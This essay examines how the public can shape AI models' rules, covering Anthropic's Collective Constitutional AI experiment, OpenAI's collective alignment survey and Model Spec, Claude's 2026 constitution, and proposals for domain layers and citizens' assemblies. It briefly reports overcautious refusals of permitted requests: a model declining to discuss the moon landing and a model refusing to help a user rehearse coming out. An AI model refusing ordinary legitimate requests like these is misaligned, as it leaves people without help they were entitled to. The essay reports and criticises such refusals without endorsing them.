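Detroit's council answers to the people of Detroit, but nobody can define the community for a language model that a billion people may use in the same way. On the same morning, a benefit claimant might ask the model to explain a letter, the caseworker who sent the letter might use it to summarise the claimant's file, and a student in another country might practise her English on it. These people have no common problem that they could define together. The model also affects the claimant twice, through the answer she reads and the summary of her file, which she may never learn about.

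A team that followed PACT, Bondi and colleagues' framework for working with communities, would try to put someone from every affected group on its advisory panel. A general-purpose model affects too many groups for a panel to include them all.

The developer has also settled most of the model's behaviour before any welfare office adopts it. OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hard rules bind everyone who uses the model, while defaults apply unless a developer or user asks for something else. For example, a user can generally get the model to insult him for fun, but nobody can get help making a bomb. A welfare office that builds a chatbot on the model could let claimants choose its tone and how much it explains. Neither the office nor the claimants could change a hard rule, so people who want a say in those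 rules have to reach the company that writes them.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write principles for a test model. Anthropic already trained its models on a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language. A model writes pairs of answers, and an AI system picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Those choices guide further training. The method suits public input because anyone who can write a sentence can write a principle.

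For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match for race, because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with friends or family, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

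On Polis, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, leaving 275. They also dropped a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because a new constitution would not enable the model to report anything.

The software sorted voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution, equivalent to roughly 85% agreement in each group. The researchers chose this cutoff to make the document comparable to Anthropic's own constitution, not on the basis of a theory of democracy. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the ranking until they had 95 too.

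*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but calls it a kind of majority rule. The scoring does protect a large opinion group from being outvoted by a larger one, but it does much less for a small group with an unusual need. Suppose 5% of participants claim welfare benefits, all of them want a certain principle, and half of everyone else agrees. If the claimants are spread evenly across the opinion groups, 52.5% of each group supports the principle, and it scores 0.28 and fails. A minority's principle can pass only if nearly everyone else supports it, as happened with the principle that the model should be accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities.

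Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's version explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's version refused to answer. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability.

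The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions less closely than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. The result makes sense if people want an impartial assistant rather than one that repeats their own views. A developer who trained a model to imitate opinion polls and called that public input would have given these participants something they hadn't asked for.

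The lower bias is encouraging, but it came from a different text, and Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about accessibility themselves. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict, which is where people are most likely to disagree.

### A thousand people in 19 countries

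For the survey in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to judge answers rather than write rules. They lived in 19 countries, with a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings.

OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. The people's rankings and the model's agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was highest on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

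That 80% agreement rate is hard to interpret. If OpenAI compared answers two at a time, random rankings would agree half the time. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, as OpenAI points out, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training rather than because the Spec reflected their views. The average can also hide a country or group that agreed far less often.

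OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. A researcher also read the answers and drafted changes by hand. This was slower but caught things the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

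The reviewers could fairly decline to adopt everything, because participants had ranked answers to particular prompts and had no reason to consider whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. But OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, or whether hearing about such risks would change their minds.

OpenAI also wrote that proposals to change rules higher in the hierarchy are less likely to succeed. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults, which users can often change themselves, and the least over hard rules, which they can't. Defaults still matter because many people never change their settings. But someone who objects to a hard rule needs a public process more than someone who dislikes the model's tone.

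### Who wrote the rules of 2026?

Both companies have since rewritten their rules. OpenAI says that many changes to the Model Spec since 2024 came from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", but it does not say which changes came from which source. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text.

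In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The division of power stayed the same. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

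Anthropic's new 79-page *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the company's hope that Claude will be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". The company asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

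The legal scholar Gilad Abiri objects that Anthropic had already shown it could ask the public. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), he writes that the new constitution does not mention the 2023 experiment and incorporates none of its lessons. The second claim is hard to establish. The 2023 participants wanted impartiality, and the new constitution has a principle about drawing on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal rigour, though Anthropic may have reached that principle without their help. Abiri's main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because he distinguishes transparency from authorisation. Anyone can read the constitution, but nobody outside the company had the power to approve or reject it. He calls the underlying problem a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to decide such principles.

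Even a constitution written by the public would not have covered every use. Abiri cites Anthropic's statement that some of its specialised models don't fully fit its constitution, and its comment to *TIME* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. The people affected by a military system are among those with the most at stake, and they are not customers.

Anthropic has consulted more widely since, though not by sampling the public. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes its discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, led researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool, Claude behaved badly much less often in several internal tests. Thoughtful outsiders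 can clearly improve a model, but the company hopes the conversations "might inform" the constitution, which is consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

### How much do people differ?

If everyone wanted the same things from a model, it would hardly matter whom a company asked. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) tested whether people do want the same things. They used 1,500 answers from English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, with little coverage of the Global South. Each worker wrote two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave, and the researchers coded which values each answer mentioned.

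Truthfulness came first, with 49%. No other value reached a quarter. But people wrote whatever came to mind, so someone who didn't mention politeness may still want it, and low figures on their own are not evidence of conflict. (Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, which adds more uncertainty.)

Better evidence comes from values that some people requested and others rejected.

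| Value | Mentioned it | Of those, wanted it | Had mixed views | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving like a human | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails on content | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

The agreement on truthfulness is also weaker than it looks. Some people meant sourced claims or expert consensus, others meant every side of a question, and others meant facts that "political correctness" might hide. A model that reports the expert consensus on vaccines satisfies the first group but may seem censored to some in the last. The public constitution of 2023 had a similar problem, since nearly everyone can vote for an objective AI without agreeing on what counts as objective.

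Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale blame part of the problem on a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main model to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. These choices don't reveal people's reasons. In a sample of 50 conversations with older models, the researchers found two in which the user had picked the answer with more mistakes. People who ask for truth can therefore make a model less truthful without noticing.

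Demographic groups differed, but not by enough for a developer to predict what any one person wants. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for a kind or supportive AI. People with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for careful, critical thinking. Most of the other differences could easily have been due to chance, and some of these could be too, because the researchers tested so many. They present the analysis as a source of hypotheses.

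Even the gap between men and others, one of the clearer results, is a poor guide to what an individual wants. If half the participants were men, about 17% of them and 29% of the others asked for kindness. Most people in both groups didn't mention it, and gender would account for only about 2% of the variation in who did. A panel with the right numbers of men, women and graduates could therefore still miss a common view. To be sure of including people who dislike guardrails, an organiser would do better to ask about guardrails when recruiting.

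Personalisation could settle some of these disagreements. One user can have a chatty model and another a terse one, and neither is worse off. Personalisation works less well for guardrails, because the person who loosens them may not be the person who gets hurt. Someone has to set limits on personalisation for everybody, and people disagree about those limits too.

### Can a representative sample speak for those most affected?

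Most people have a similar stake in whether a model should volunteer political opinions, so a random sample of the public is probably the fairest group to ask. Other rules matter a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. One participant in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study was frustrated that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. The guardrail was presumably meant to protect people in distress, and a survey of the general public might well have supported it, because few respondents would ever have needed that kind of help.

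Small groups have little influence on the results of a random sample. If 1% of adults belong to a group, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of its members. The margin of error on their views is around 30 percentage points, and if all ten object to a rule, overall support for it falls by at most one point. A developer could recruit 300 more people from the group and report their answers separately, but it would still have to decide which groups should be surveyed this way and how much weight to give their answers relative to everyone else's.

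Recruitment can make this worse by excluding people the model affects. Anthropic's experiment excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, and OpenAI's excluded people who couldn't read English. But an elderly claimant who has never heard of a chatbot may depend on a caseworker who uses one. In Dong and colleagues' surveys, non-claimants misjudged what claimants wanted, so we have no reason to expect a general sample to represent the views of the people it leaves out.

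### Tests built from what people report

Dai, a researcher who ran a small conference on public feedback at Berkeley in August 2026, wants the public to help evaluate models after release. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) starts from the premises that people have important things to say about their experience of AI but decision-makers seldom listen, and that evaluations can influence consequential decisions. An evaluation built from public feedback might therefore convey people's experiences in a form developers already use.

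This reverses the order of the earlier experiments. Participants in 2023 had to imagine what a good chatbot would do, but someone who has missed an appeal deadline because of a wrong answer knows what went wrong. If claimants reported 200 such mistakes, researchers could turn each into a test question for every new model.

Dai acknowledges that it is hard to say who the public is. Users are one candidate, and their conversations show how people actually use a model. But these records omit why someone asked and what happened afterwards, and they exclude people who are affected by AI but don't use it. Researchers can ask study participants about such things, though in a more artificial setting. Academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and Dai and the others at the conference were unsure how this affects who takes part. Opinion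 polls reach a broader public but are useful only for coarse judgements, such as whether people generally support or oppose new data centres.

Another option is to let anyone report a problem, instead of recruiting people and asking them about a subject researchers chose. This can reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about. But 200 reports of wrong deadlines could come from 1,000 conversations or from ten million, and people with little time or little English are less likely to file one, so reports are better for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. An evaluation also gives the public evidence without giving them a veto, since a developer can read the results and do nothing.

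### One domain at a time

In 2024 Harini Suresh and co-authors proposed that people take part in AI design at a layer between the general-purpose model and individual applications, with each such layer serving one domain. This makes the affected community much easier to identify. Nobody can list everyone a general-purpose model affects, but it is possible to find the claimants, advisers and caseworkers affected by a layer built for one country's benefits system.

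In benefits advice, for example, they could agree on a shared set of test questions, on the mistakes that matter most, and on when a chatbot must hand over to a person. Every welfare office that wanted a chatbot would then use the same standards, whichever company's model it bought. If 300 offices each held their own consultation, claimants would answer much the same questions 300 times. More likely, the consultations would stop after the first few offices.

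The layer has to work with whatever model the developer supplies. Claimants could require a chatbot to give the date of every appeal deadline, but they couldn't change the model's hard rules, and an update might undo behaviour they had tested. They would need the money to test again after every update, and offices would have to be willing to stop using a model that failed. Some uses also have no obvious domain. Someone who talks to a chatbot about debt, a divorce and a sick child in one evening could be counted as a member of three communities or of none.

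### Assemblies for decisions that cross borders

Questions about the general model need a wider forum. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". It also wants everyone affected by local decisions about AI to inform those decisions. It launched a white paper in July 2026 and later that month published recommendations for the United Nations' next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it began workshops to design a toolkit for communities to hold their own assemblies.

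In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They argue that companies and governments would do better to slow down together than to race, but each fears that the others will abandon the slowdown. Outside evaluators can check what a company is doing, but a rival has little reason to trust the result if the company hires them and sets the risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown also needs a witness whom every side finds credible.

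If organisers drew the 1,000 members of a single global assembly by lot, New Zealand would on average have fewer than one, and Māori speakers would almost certainly have none. A local assembly could include Māori speakers and let them talk in their own language. But communities with active charities would hold more assemblies than others, and someone would have to combine hundreds of reports into one recommendation. Whoever wrote it would have much the same power as the researchers who chose which statements entered the public constitution.

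An assembly would also need some way to bind a company to its recommendations. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) argues that a US law dictating the contents of a model's constitution would run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Governments have more freedom as customers, and the US government already uses purchasing rules to influence the values of the models it buys. It could write an assembly's recommendations into those rules, but a later administration could remove them.
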